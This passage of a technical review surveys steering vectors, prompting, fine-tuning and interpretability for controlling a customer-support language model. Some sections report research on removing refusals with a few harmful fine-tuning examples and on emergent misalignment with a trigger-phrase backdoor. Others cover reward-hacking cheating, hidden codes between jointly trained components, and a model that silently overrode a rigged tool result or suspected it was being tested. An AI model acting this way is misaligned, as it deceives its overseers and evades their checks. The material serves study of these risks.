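$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \, \max(0,\, w \cdot h + b)\, z.$$

Here $z$ is the steering vector, and $w$ and $b$ determine where it acts. In the main version, training adjusts all three until the steered activations resemble those of a prompted model. This is the same kind of context-dependent vector as in Astra's edit, apart from the cut-off at zero and the constant $b$.

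The table shows how strongly Llama 3.1 8B's replies expressed an unwanted trait under each method, averaged over evil, flattery and making things up. It gives results at two levels of coherence, 80 out of 100 and the higher level that prompting achieved.

| Method | Trait score at coherence 80 | Trait score at prompting's coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector, difference of averages, one layer | 49.8 | 30.2 |
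| Fixed vector trained to imitate a prompt, one layer | 89.0 | 50.1 |
| PSR, one layer | 98.8 | 74.7 |
| Fixed vectors trained to imitate a prompt, all layers | 98.9 | 91.3 |
| PSR, all layers | 99.2 | 96.4 |
| Prompt | not applicable | 95.7 |

When steering was applied at a single layer, varying its strength from token to token raised the trait score from 50.1 to 74.7 without any loss of coherence. When steering was applied at all layers, varying the strength mattered much less. On the two other models tested, fixed vectors trained in the same way scored 95.8 and 83.6, compared with 92.5 and 83.9 for PSR. Most of the improvement over ordinary steering therefore seems to come from imitating a successful prompt throughout the network, though varying the strength also helps.

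PSR also beat prompting on AxBench, scoring 0.87 against 0.73 on the smaller model and 1.12 against 1.08 on the larger one, though the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant. Prompting still did better on some formatting instructions, such as a request for three sections, because a vector for "use sections" can't specify how many.

Prompting also lowered coherence in the formatting test. Averaged over four models, coherence fell from 93.5 without an instruction to 87.4 with one, although the requested format itself may explain part of the drop. Prompted models followed the instruction 71.7% of the time. Adding single-layer PSR to the prompt raised this to 87.9% but lowered coherence further, to 84.2. Developers with access to a model's activations may therefore get the best control by combining prompting and steering.

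### Steering only the start of a reply

Another way to limit the damage is to stop adding the vector early. In *prefix steering*, the program adds it only at the last token of the prompt and perhaps at the first few tokens of the reply. Later tokens can still draw on the changed ones through attention, just as they draw on an instruction in the prompt. Zhu and Zhu (2026) tested prefix steering this October in *One Token Can Be Enough*. They prove that for one attention head, with everything else fixed and under a mild condition, changing one existing token can have exactly the same effect as adding a prompt token.

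A push at one token has to be stronger than a push at many. If the program would otherwise add the vector with strength $\lambda$ at a set of positions $S$, the matching strength at a single position $j$ is approximately

$$\beta = \lambda \, \frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j},$$

where $a_i$ is the attention that a later token pays to position $i$. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and position $j$ receives a quarter of the attention paid to the whole set. Then $\beta = 0.4$. Among the strengths that Zhu and Zhu tested on attention outputs, the predicted one gave the closest match, but they chose strengths for the behavioural tests by trial.

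Those tests used four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five behaviours: refusing harmful requests, sounding positive, being polite, ending a maths solution with a boxed answer, and ending one with an unboxed answer. Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control gained by steering the whole reply, and it generally preserved more accuracy on exam and maths questions. Steering at the start of a reply changed the format of the final answer after up to about 4,000 tokens of reasoning.

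Prompting did well on positive tone, politeness and boxed answers. Steering was stronger on refusals and unboxed answers, where the instruction goes against the models' tendency to box answers. These results favor prompting for a polite support assistant. The selection rule was also lenient toward steering. It accepted any setting that kept at least 80% of the original accuracy on 50 tuning examples, and few companies would accept losing up to a fifth of their assistant's accuracy to make it more polite.

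A sidecar that updates its state once per turn could easily use prefix steering, because it only needs to send one signal before each reply. It can also leave steering off when the customer is calm. Most of these experiments steered every reply, so they measure the loss of coherence and other abilities while steering is on.

### Side effects in fluent text

Steering can change a model's replies in unintended ways even when they remain readable. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found directions in Llama 3.1 8B for valence and arousal, two of the three numbers in Subaharan's simulated mood. They then steered the model along each direction and measured how often it refused harmful requests.

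| Arousal strength | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 93.5% | 90.0% | 86.5% | 82.5% | 59.5% |

At a strength of +0.45, the model refused only 5% of these requests, but 29% to 71% of outputs in the refusal tests no longer resembled normal text. Qwen3-14B provides cleaner evidence because its refusals fell from 89.5% to 67.0% while fewer than 1% of its outputs broke down.

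Higher arousal also made Llama more sycophantic. On political questions, its answers matched the user's stated opinion 78% of the time without steering, 84% with steering at +0.30, and 61% at −0.30. The rise was smaller on philosophy questions, from 69% to 71%.

A developer who wants a calm assistant would lower arousal instead, which can cause the opposite problem. Lowering it to −0.45 increased refusals from 20% to 86% on harmless questions that sound dangerous. Much of the text had also broken down at that strength, but the increase still suggests that a calmer assistant might refuse to tell a customer how to kill a frozen program.

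Sun and colleagues trace part of the effect to a few words. About 83% of Llama's refusals began with "I", usually in "I can't", compared with 5% of its helpful replies. The arousal direction directly changes the probabilities of such words. When they froze the scores of 21 telltale words at their values for the first token, refusals of harmful requests fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, even without steering. Freezing 21 random words had no effect.

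Ordinary ability tests could easily miss changes in refusal and sycophancy. Maths accuracy stayed within 1% of its original level at strengths up to 0.10, and instruction-following stayed within 2% at strengths up to 0.20. Prompts can cause the same side effect. One negative emotional phrase at the start of the prompt increased refusals by 30%. A sidecar that changes an agent's mood by either method therefore needs tests of refusal and sycophancy across the whole range of moods.

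Moods may also alter how well an agent works. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B along valence, arousal and dominance while it planned and carried out multi-step tasks. Success was highest at moderate settings and fell towards the extremes. The best setting for each dimension raised success by 16% to 28% relative to the neutral setting, but these figures exaggerate the gain because the best setting was chosen using the same tasks. The drop at the extremes is the more useful finding for anyone whose state model can push a mood too far.

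### What fine-tuning makes a model forget

A fine-tuned model usually writes fluently but tends to get worse at other tasks. Dan Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on code and mathematics in 2024, then tested them on common-sense and science questions. Models trained with LoRA kept more of their earlier ability than fully fine-tuned models did, but they usually learned less of the new subject. More fine-tuning tends to increase control and reduce quality, as stronger steering does.

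The kind of training changes that curve. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld and colleagues compared models that performed equally well on a new task and found that those trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less than those trained by imitation. A model's distance from the original, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence on the new task, predicted most of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own replies, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. Imitation pulls the model towards someone else's replies, even those it was very unlikely to write.

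This seems to be the opposite of what happened in the negotiation games, where reinforcement learning ruined the networks' language. The results plausibly differ because those networks were tiny, their rewards didn't measure language quality, and in the worst cases nothing kept them close to their starting point. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model reduces forgetting, as does mixing general examples into the training data, but these methods slow learning or require more computation.

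Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on harmless instruction data also weakened refusals, though less. A company that trains its assistant on polite conversations should therefore retest refusals, as it would after adding an arousal vector.

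### When narrow training spreads

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it behave badly on subjects unrelated to code. For example, it recommended that AI should rule over humans. They called this effect *emergent misalignment*. The training data consisted of 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the reply didn't mention. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on a wider set chosen in advance. The original model gave none on the selected questions.

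The insecure code alone didn't cause the wider misbehaviour, since training on the same answers had no such effect when the users in the data asked for insecure code for a security class. The model seems to have learned something about the character who would give those answers, and not just how to write them. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase. Its wider misbehaviour then appeared only with the phrase, so it would have passed safety tests that left the phrase out.

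Later work made the effect easier to produce and harder to detect. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, but 99% were coherent, so a check for fluent text would not reveal the problem. For an earlier model trained on insecure code, 67% of answers were coherent.

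A rank-1 LoRA update was enough to cause it. Like Astra's edit, this update is a context-dependent steering vector stored in the weights. The distinction between the two methods matters less here than what the vector represents and how often it acts. In fine-tuning, the training data determines the vector, and the developer may not find out what it represents until the model misbehaves.

Several remedies work fairly well. OpenAI researchers found that training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples restored its behaviour. Anthropic researchers added the vector for an unwanted trait during training, so the weights needed to change less in that direction, and then removed it before use. This limited the change in character with little loss on a general knowledge test. In another Anthropic experiment, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned elsewhere. Telling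 the models during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, although they still cheated.

These experiments used bad examples or rewards that a model could get by cheating, so they don't imply that training on good support conversations would make an assistant malicious. But the developer still has reason to read the conversations before training, because any in which staff calmed customers with invented excuses could teach the model that dishonesty is part of the job.

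### The costs side by side

A developer can remove a LoRA update to restore the original model, but this also removes the wanted behaviour. Removing only a side effect takes more training. With steering, the developer can lower the strength for a single reply, although cached activations and text already written still reflect the earlier strength.

| Method | Typical damage | Can the developer switch it off? | Strength of evidence |
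|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector on every token | Relevance and coherence fall as strength rises; refusals and sycophancy can shift | Yes, at any token, with some traces left | Strong for the loss of quality, including human ratings; mostly from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters |
| PSR or prefix steering | Usually smaller losses at similar control | Yes, as above | Moderate; one main study of each |
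| Prompt or written advice | Small loss of coherence; poor advice lowers accuracy, though trained advisors left unrelated abilities mostly intact | Yes, by removing the text | Strong for coherence; moderate for other abilities |
| Fine-tuning by imitation | Forgetting and weaker refusals; bad examples can cause wider misbehaviour | Only by restoring the old weights, which also removes the wanted behaviour | Strong that these effects occur; their size depends on the data |
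| Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning | Less forgetting for the same gain; learned cheating can spread | As for imitation | Moderate |

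## Whether the sidecar's record explains the agent's behaviour

When the calm assistant refuses a harmless question or snaps at a customer, its developer will look for the reason in the sidecar's log. The developer may find the log easy to read and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Whether the log explains a reply depends on the answers to four questions.

| Question | How the support assistant's log can fail |
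|---|---|
| Can a person read the state? | The state is a list of 64 learned numbers, like the output of Li and colleagues' planner, and nobody knows what the twelfth one means |
| Is it accurate? | A customer writes "Wonderful, another week without my parcel", and the log shows a tension of 0.1 because the classifier missed the sarcasm |
| Did it cause the action? | The log shows a tension of 0.68 and an instruction to apologise, but the generator would have apologised anyway |
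| Did anything else cause it too? | The log shows "calm", but the generator reacts directly to the customer's insults and writes a curt reply |

A person can check readability by looking at the log, and accuracy by comparing it with human ratings of the same conversations. The questions about causes need experiments, because the generator reads the customer's words as well as the sidecar's signal. Let $x$ be a complaint full of insults and $x'$ the same complaint without them, and let $c$ and $c'$ be the signals the sidecar sends in response. If $P(x,c)$ is the probability of a curt reply, the effect of the insults splits into two parts:

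$$P(x,c) - P(x',c') = \underbrace{P(x,c) - P(x,c')}_{\text{through the signal}} + \underbrace{P(x,c') - P(x',c')}_{\text{directly}}.$$

Suppose the assistant replies curtly to 5% of polite complaints. It replies curtly to 40% of insulting complaints when the sidecar sends the signal meant for a polite customer, and to 15% when the sidecar sends an instruction to stay calm. The insults therefore raise the rate of curt replies by 35 points directly, and the calming instruction lowers it by 25. The log records high tension and the instruction to stay calm, which explains why curt replies aren't more common, but nothing in it explains the remaining curt replies. The developer can measure both effects because a sidecar lets them pair any conversation with any signal.

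### Changing the record

*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) turns this kind of experiment into a benchmark. A language model reads about an event and is given fields that hold reasons, memories and constraints. It then picks one of six actions, such as choosing option A, vetoing or deferring. One field, the *decisive* field, determines the right action. Jia removes that field or replaces it with one from another event, and checks whether the action changes to match. Changes to irrelevant details should not change the action.

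In the strictest test, Qwen2.5-32B chose the right action 99.8% of the time with the decisive field and 3.7% of the time without it. Removing all the fields lowered the average accuracy of four models by 55 points, and supplying fields from the wrong event lowered it by almost 90.

Jia's milder test is closer to the sidecar case. When Jia removed the decisive field less thoroughly, the same four models lost only 4 points on average, presumably because they could work out the right action from what was left in the prompt. Similarly, if a developer deletes the support assistant's tension score, the insults are still in the conversation, so the assistant may well still apologise.

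The swaps also showed that a model can faithfully follow a false record. Given a decisive field from the wrong event, GPT-5.4-mini took the action that belonged to that event 95.8% of the time, and Qwen3-max did so 53.3% of the time. If a software fault attaches one customer's tension score to another customer's conversation, the assistant may apologise to a happy customer. The log would correctly identify the cause of the apology but be wrong about the customer. Jia added a simple program that checks whether the field belongs to the current event and defers if it doesn't. This cut the rate for both models to 3.3%, without a second model call.

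In the tests with GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-max, the decisive field contained the code of the action to take. Using it was closer to following an instruction than to interpreting a state, so it isn't surprising that both models scored 100% when that field was the only information they had about the event. A generator may respond much less reliably to a state value such as a tension of 0.68, which doesn't specify an action. Jia says that "causal" refers here only to what the experimenter changed in the prompt. The results don't identify the process inside the model that led to the action.

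In one of Jia's tests, agents' reports of their own state hardly matched their actions. The agents filled in a form with their action, reasons, memories, vetoes and self-state, and Jia scored from 0 to 1 how well each of the other entries matched the action. Vetoes scored nearly 1, reasons and memories about 0.5, and self-state about 0.003. The scoring method may be partly responsible for the low self-state score, because the same kind of agent did well on a separate test of whether its actions stayed consistent with its earlier self. Still, a mood is a kind of self-state, so a developer shouldn't assume that a reported mood affects the agent's action.

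How closely actions follow the decisive state may also help predict an agent's mistakes. Jia gave six models 300 reports of real software problems and asked which files needed changing. A statistical model based on ordinary clues, such as the agent's confidence and consistency, ranked a random success above a random failure 87.3% of the time. Adding a score for how closely the agent's actions followed the decisive state raised this to 93.5%. The test covered only finding the right files, not repairing them.

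An edit can also fail because the same information appears elsewhere. *Computation, Not Memory* describes an experiment that changed a file's status from locked to unlocked in a model's written reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, the change made the command to move the file about 67 times more likely, but the model never moved it. The rest of the reasoning still reflected the old status. After one such edit, a related model's reasoning listed a file as "unlocked (don't touch)" and named a different file as the only unlocked one. Someone who looked only at the final commands would conclude that the status entry had no influence, so a developer with access to the output probabilities should compare those too.

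A model may have good reason to ignore an edited record. If the developer sets the tension to zero while the customer is still shouting, the record contradicts the conversation, and the generator might reasonably follow the conversation. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) deals with this by varying the instructions. Its experiments keep the original input, edit the model's structured reasoning and ask only for the final verdict. Some versions of the prompt include a warning that the reasoning may have been altered, and the strongest version instructs the model to treat the reasoning as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". For the support assistant, changing the tension from 0.68 to 0.5 would be a more realistic test than changing it to zero.

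### When a label hides extra information

A record can be incomplete even if the logged number causes the action, because the number may carry information not covered by its label. Researchers call this *leakage* and have studied it mostly in *concept-bottleneck models*. These models first predict named concepts from the input, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then predict the answer, such as the bird's species, from those concepts alone. A sidecar with named state variables works similarly.

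Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, gave the key demonstration with pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and a second network to tell from those two predictions whether the digit was odd or even. The pictures included no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". The second network should therefore have done no better than chance, but it was right 69% of the time.

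The predictions were probabilities, and small differences between them depended on the shape of the digit. The "is a 4" output roughly preserved the order of the pictures along the main axis on which they differ, and position on that axis is enough to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy. The second network used this extra information, although nobody had trained the first network to help with the task.

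Leakage can be worse if the two parts train together. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues labelled only two of three independent facts, and the answer was "yes" if at least two of the three were true. In half the cases, exactly one of the labelled facts is true, so the answer depends on the third. A model given only the two labels can therefore rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case at most 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The jointly trained model did so 99.9% of the time, so its two labelled outputs must have carried information about the third fact.

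Suppose a developer trains the support assistant's state model and signal together, with a reward for satisfied customers. The controller might learn to use the third decimal place of the tension score to record whether the customer wants a refund. Scores of 0.681 and 0.684 would look the same to anyone reading the log but lead to different replies. The hand-written version cannot learn such a code. This risk comes from training the controller on results, which is also how advisors and planners learn to be useful.

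Two tests can reveal leakage. One, described in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), shuffles the concept labels among the training pictures, so that they no longer mean anything, and retrains the model. If the model depends on the meaning of its concepts, its accuracy should fall to chance. Accuracy fell to or near chance for a design that passes on only yes-or-no values, but barely fell for a common design that passes on continuous values. Rounding the tension score to "high" or "low" would therefore help, but Mahinpei and colleagues warn that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about the input.

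*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the other test, which replaces the predicted concepts with the correct ones. This should improve the answers. If they get worse, the model was relying on something that the correction removed. For the support assistant, the developer could replace the tension scores with people's ratings and see whether customers get better replies.

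A few named concepts can't determine every word a language model writes. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) therefore gave Llama 3 8B two parallel layers before its output, one with a named neuron for each category of text and one without labels. They tested whether the named neurons correctly identified a text's category, then switched on one neuron at a time and checked whether the model wrote text of that category.

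| Texts | Categories | Neurons identify the category | Writing follows the neuron, ordinary training | Writing follows the neuron, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2 | 97% | 57% | 82% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 98% | 69% | 95% |
| AG News | 4 | 94% | 52% | 85% |
| DBpedia | 14 | 99% | 21% | 76% |

After ordinary training, the DBpedia neurons were readable and almost always accurate, but they had little control over what the model wrote because it relied on the unlabelled layer instead. In *adversarial training*, a small classifier is trained to identify the category from the unlabelled layer, while training also changes that layer until the classifier fails. The model then has to use the named neurons. Adversarial training hardly affected the neurons' accuracy. It made the text clearly less predictable to another language model on SST2, but predictability barely changed on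 the other three datasets.

In a sidecar system, the conversation corresponds to the unlabelled layer. The developer can't train the frozen generator to ignore insults in the conversation, but the sidecar could remove them by paraphrasing each message before the generator reads it. The log would then account for more of the assistant's behaviour, though the paraphrase might also omit information the assistant needs.

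Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that removing all leakage is often a mistake. A list of concepts rarely covers everything a task requires; a model can't reliably recognise reptiles, for example, if its list omits scales. Blocking leakage in such a model lowers its accuracy and still leaves the explanation incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training concept-based models to give the right answer even when all their concept values are replaced with the true ones, which preserves both accuracy and the ability to correct them. A tension score is also an incomplete list of concepts, so a support assistant that has only this score must rely on something else to decide whether to offer a refund. A developer may reasonably accept this as long as nobody treats the score as a full explanation.

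### More capacity, less to read

Records with a small vocabulary, such as Koyluoglu's form with fixed options or the intents that Cicero recorded for its messages, are easy to read because they can express so little. A link between two models' activations can carry much more. Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026), in *The Bicameral Model*, joined two frozen copies of a small language model in this way. The *primary* model reads the question and writes the answer, while the *auxiliary* operates a tool such as a calculator. At each token, a trained link mixes the primary's activations $h_p$ into the auxiliary's activations $h_a$:

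$$h_a \leftarrow (1-\sigma)\,h_a + \sigma f(h_p).$$

The network $f$ translates between the two models. The *gate* $\sigma$, a value between 0 and 1 that depends on $h_a$, sets how much gets through. A similar link runs in the other direction. Flamant and colleagues trained the links on examples of answers and tool calls, but did not specify what information the links should carry.

In one test, the auxiliary could run Python programs. It wrote code for the specific maths problem using only the primary's activations, without seeing the problem's text. The pair solved 127 problems that the primary got wrong on its own. But the pair solved only 62.5% overall, compared with 81.6% for the primary with written reasoning, so linking the two models also caused many failures.

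The value of the extra capacity depends on what the models need to exchange. On arithmetic with a calculator, the linked pair was right 95.7% of the time, and two agents that exchanged written messages were right 98.4% of the time. On logic puzzles, which involve many clues at once, the linked pair solved 64.7% and the agents that exchanged text solved about 30%. Part of that gap arises because the 0.6-billion-parameter models are weak. In 7% to 9% of the puzzles, the primary model in the text-based pair received a correct solution but copied it out wrongly, which a larger model would probably do less often. Text might therefore do better with stronger models, and people can read it.

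A log of the gate would only partly explain the agent's behaviour, because it would show when information passed between the models and in which direction, but not what the information was. In one arithmetic problem, the link to the auxiliary was most active at words such as "sum" and "total", and the link back was most active when the calculator returned 2300.87. Flamant and colleagues could work out much of the content because calculators and Python require exact written input, so the auxiliary had to turn what it received into text. If one model passed a mood to another through such a link, neither would have to put it into words.

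### Reading the state of an ordinary model

Defenders of fine-tuning can reply to the argument from auditability that there is less reason to build a separate state if researchers can read the one an ordinary model already has. This reply is getting stronger. In May 2026 Anthropic published the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), a method that translates activations into English.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build an NLA from two further copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a short description. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and produces a vector $\hat{h}$ that should match the original. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match. The standard score is

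$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation vector. The score is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average and 1 if every match is perfect. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions missed 20% to 40% of the variation.

The verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code, which would be another form of leakage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. The same test would work on a sidecar that sends written advice. If a paraphrase no longer helps the generator, the original wording carried information that a reader of the log would miss.

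Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. The NLA descriptions showed that the model had begun to treat the user as a Russian speaker even before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language.

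In another case, the researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then used its own result. Deception came up in the descriptions only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate method for tracing causes inside the network supported the finding that the model had relied on its own result.

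The descriptions also revealed suspicions that were absent from the model's written reasoning. In a simulated scenario that gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer, one description read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, produced signs that the model believed it was being tested, compared with under 1% of real conversations. A sidecar's log could easily miss such a suspicion, because it contains only the variables its developer thought to include.

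In a further test, an AI agent had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a smaller Claude model. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in under 3% of attempts with other tools and in 12% to 15% with an NLA, so most attempts failed even with the NLA.

NLAs have serious limitations as a record. Their descriptions often include false details about the text the model has read, such as quotations that don't appear in it. A reader can check those details against the text, but can't check claims about what the model was thinking this way. Broad themes are more reliable than specific details, as are claims that recur at several tokens. The verbaliser is a large language model and might infer things that the activations don't contain. It also writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.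 Sampling tokens can miss things, as in the blackmail tests, where descriptions of 50 random tokens from each response revealed suspicion less often than the model's own words did.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. Their NLAs also revealed things that the model, Qwen3-8B, could not reliably report itself, such as a writer's native language. With longer training, however, some scores on audit tasks fell even as the reconstructions continued to improve, because a description can help to rebuild an activation without being useful to an auditor.

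Bazzani and Mossing had less success identifying what caused an answer. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got that question wrong, they removed the square to see whether the answer changed. A judge then had to tell from the NLA's description alone whether the square had caused the mistake. The judge's accuracy improved early in training and then stopped improving, and none of the improvements to the method raised it much. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

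This fits other evidence that a model can represent information that does not govern its actions. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents in a simple grid world and concluded that being able to decode information "does not by itself imply that it governs behaviour". Editing the agents' written reasoning changed their preferred actions a great deal, and much more than editing an internal representation that predicted how decisive they would be did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its title.

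Researchers can also experiment by editing an NLA's description. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to refer to a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and steered the model along the difference between them. This worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Editing a sidecar's state is much simpler and more exact.

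A developer could also combine the two methods by running an NLA on the frozen generator just before a reply that the log marks as calm. If the NLA's description mentioned irritation at the customer's insults, the developer would know to change those insults in the next test.

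## Replacing the generator, and training it to follow the controller

New language models come out every few months, so the company that runs the support assistant will eventually want to replace its generator. The tension rule is simple arithmetic and works with any model, but the parts that connect it to the generator may not work with a new one, depending mostly on the kind of signal the sidecar sends.

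### Why text moves between models and vectors don't

A written instruction such as "apologise for the delay, but not for the price" works with any model that has learned English. The new generator may follow it better or worse than the old one, but Asawa and colleagues' advisors helped generators from other companies without being retrained.

A steering vector is a list of numbers, and the same numbers can stand for something else in another network. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, explain this with a change of coordinates. Replace the activations $h$ at one layer with $Mh$, where $M$ is an invertible matrix, and cancel the change in the next weight matrix $W$:

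$$(W M^{-1})(M h) = W h.$$

The altered network produces the same output as the original, but a steering vector $v$ must be replaced by $Mv$ to have the same effect. If $M$ is a quarter turn in two dimensions, a "calm" vector of (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), and a developer who still adds (1, 0) pushes the network in an unrelated direction. Training starts from random weights, so nothing makes two separately trained models use the same coordinates. Their activations may also differ in length. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers at each layer, and Gemma 3 12B has 3,840.

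Two versions of one model are an exception, because both start from the same trained weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compares the Instruct and Think versions of OLMo-3-7B. In one test, a version's own direction for a trait reduced the error in predicting text with that trait by 61.3%, and the other version's direction reduced it by 57.3%. An old vector may therefore still work after a minor update to the generator.

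### Translating a vector

For unrelated models, a developer can run the same texts through both and fit a map from one set of activations to the other:

$$h_B \approx M h_A + k, \qquad v_B = M v_A.$$

The constant $k$ drops out of the second formula because a steering vector is a difference between two activations.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted such maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, using 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia. They then translated directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment that hadn't been used to fit the maps. With side effects on unrelated text held equal, the translated vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of a vector built in the receiving model. For a third direction, which makes a model respond that it doesn't know an answer, the range was 30% to 79%.

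Some sidecars also read activations, for example to detect an angry customer. In the tests of truthfulness and sentiment, translated classifiers kept 81% to 91% of their advantage over chance. These percentages overstate how well they transferred, because the original classifiers were almost perfect and the scale compresses differences near its maximum. On a scale that corrects for this, they kept 65% to 79%, and they still did better than the steering vectors in 9 of 12 comparisons. After a change of generator, a sidecar may therefore still recognise anger fairly well while its "calm" vector loses much of its effect.

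Murphy and Brostow found that an even simpler map works for individual words. Most current models rescale their activations before each layer uses them, so rotations are the only change of coordinates that the next layer can cancel. They therefore fitted a single rotation for each pair of models, using vectors that each make a model more likely to write a particular word. They fitted it on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Steering towards "dog" should also favour "puppy" over "carburetor", and across 56 pairs of models, the pattern of such side effects from the translated vectors correlated at 0.72 to 0.78 with the pattern from the receiving model's own vectors. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.78 to 0.85. A mood is probably harder to translate than a word, since a calm reply depends on many words at once.

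A good average can include complete failures. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, took vectors that make a model answer in another language and moved them between Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The transferred vectors worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, and tended to do worse for rarer ones. Vectors for format instructions transferred less well than those for language.

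A high score for a translated vector also means little if the original vector barely worked. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites an experiment by Agarwal on 20 ordered pairs of models, in which translated vectors won 71.0% of comparisons and the receiving models' own vectors won 68.0%, a difference that was not significant. The baseline was 65.7%, so the models' own vectors added only about two points.

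### What recalibration costs

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, learned activation maps for 42 ordered pairs of models from about 1,000 conversations. Each translation took 0.06 milliseconds. That is fast enough to translate the new generator's activations into the old one's coordinates during a conversation, so an old classifier could work on them without modification. The researchers also found that no layer has a single counterpart in the other model. They reconstructed the activations best when each layer drew on a band of neighbouring layers.

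Rebuilding a vector is often simpler than translating it. If the company kept the calm and curt replies it used to make the first "calm" vector, say 200 of them, it can run them through the new generator and average again. This takes far less computation than running 12,800 texts through two models, and the vector comes directly from the new model. Translation is more useful for a company that has hundreds of vectors or no longer has the examples.

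Either way, the developer has to choose the layer and strength again and repeat the tests for coherence, refusals and sycophancy. This work probably takes more effort than making the vector.

Fine-tuning also has to be repeated, because a LoRA update changes weight matrices that the new model doesn't have. The training examples can be reused, as they can for a vector. But training on an example takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model on it, and fine-tuning usually needs many more examples than a vector does. Moving a sidecar therefore takes less computation, although a sidecar that uses activations can't be moved to a new model unchanged.

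### When the task changes

Changing the task may take less work than changing the model. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studies vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning more open about hints that influenced its answer. Their effect depended much more on where they were applied than on which questions they were built from. For example, vectors built from any of the datasets worked on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Latent-IM's vectors, which came from a map-drawing task, also worked in kitchen conversations. A developer with a new task should therefore try the old vector before collecting new examples.

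The new task may also not need a controller. *The Cognitive Companion* (Khan and Khan, 2026), a small feasibility study from April, tests a module that checks an agent for signs that it is repeating itself, drifting off the subject or stuck. When the module finds them, it adds advice to the agent's prompt. One version uses a language model to diagnose the agent every two steps, which took about 11% of the running time. The other applies a simple classifier to the agent's activations, which added no measurable delay.

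Khan and Khan tested both versions on six tasks with Gemma 4 E4B. The table shows how much reasoning quality changed, as a multiple of the typical spread between runs.

| Task | Expected problem | Language-model version | Classifier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | Repetition | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | Repetition | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Designing a start-up | Drift | 0.00 | 0.00 |
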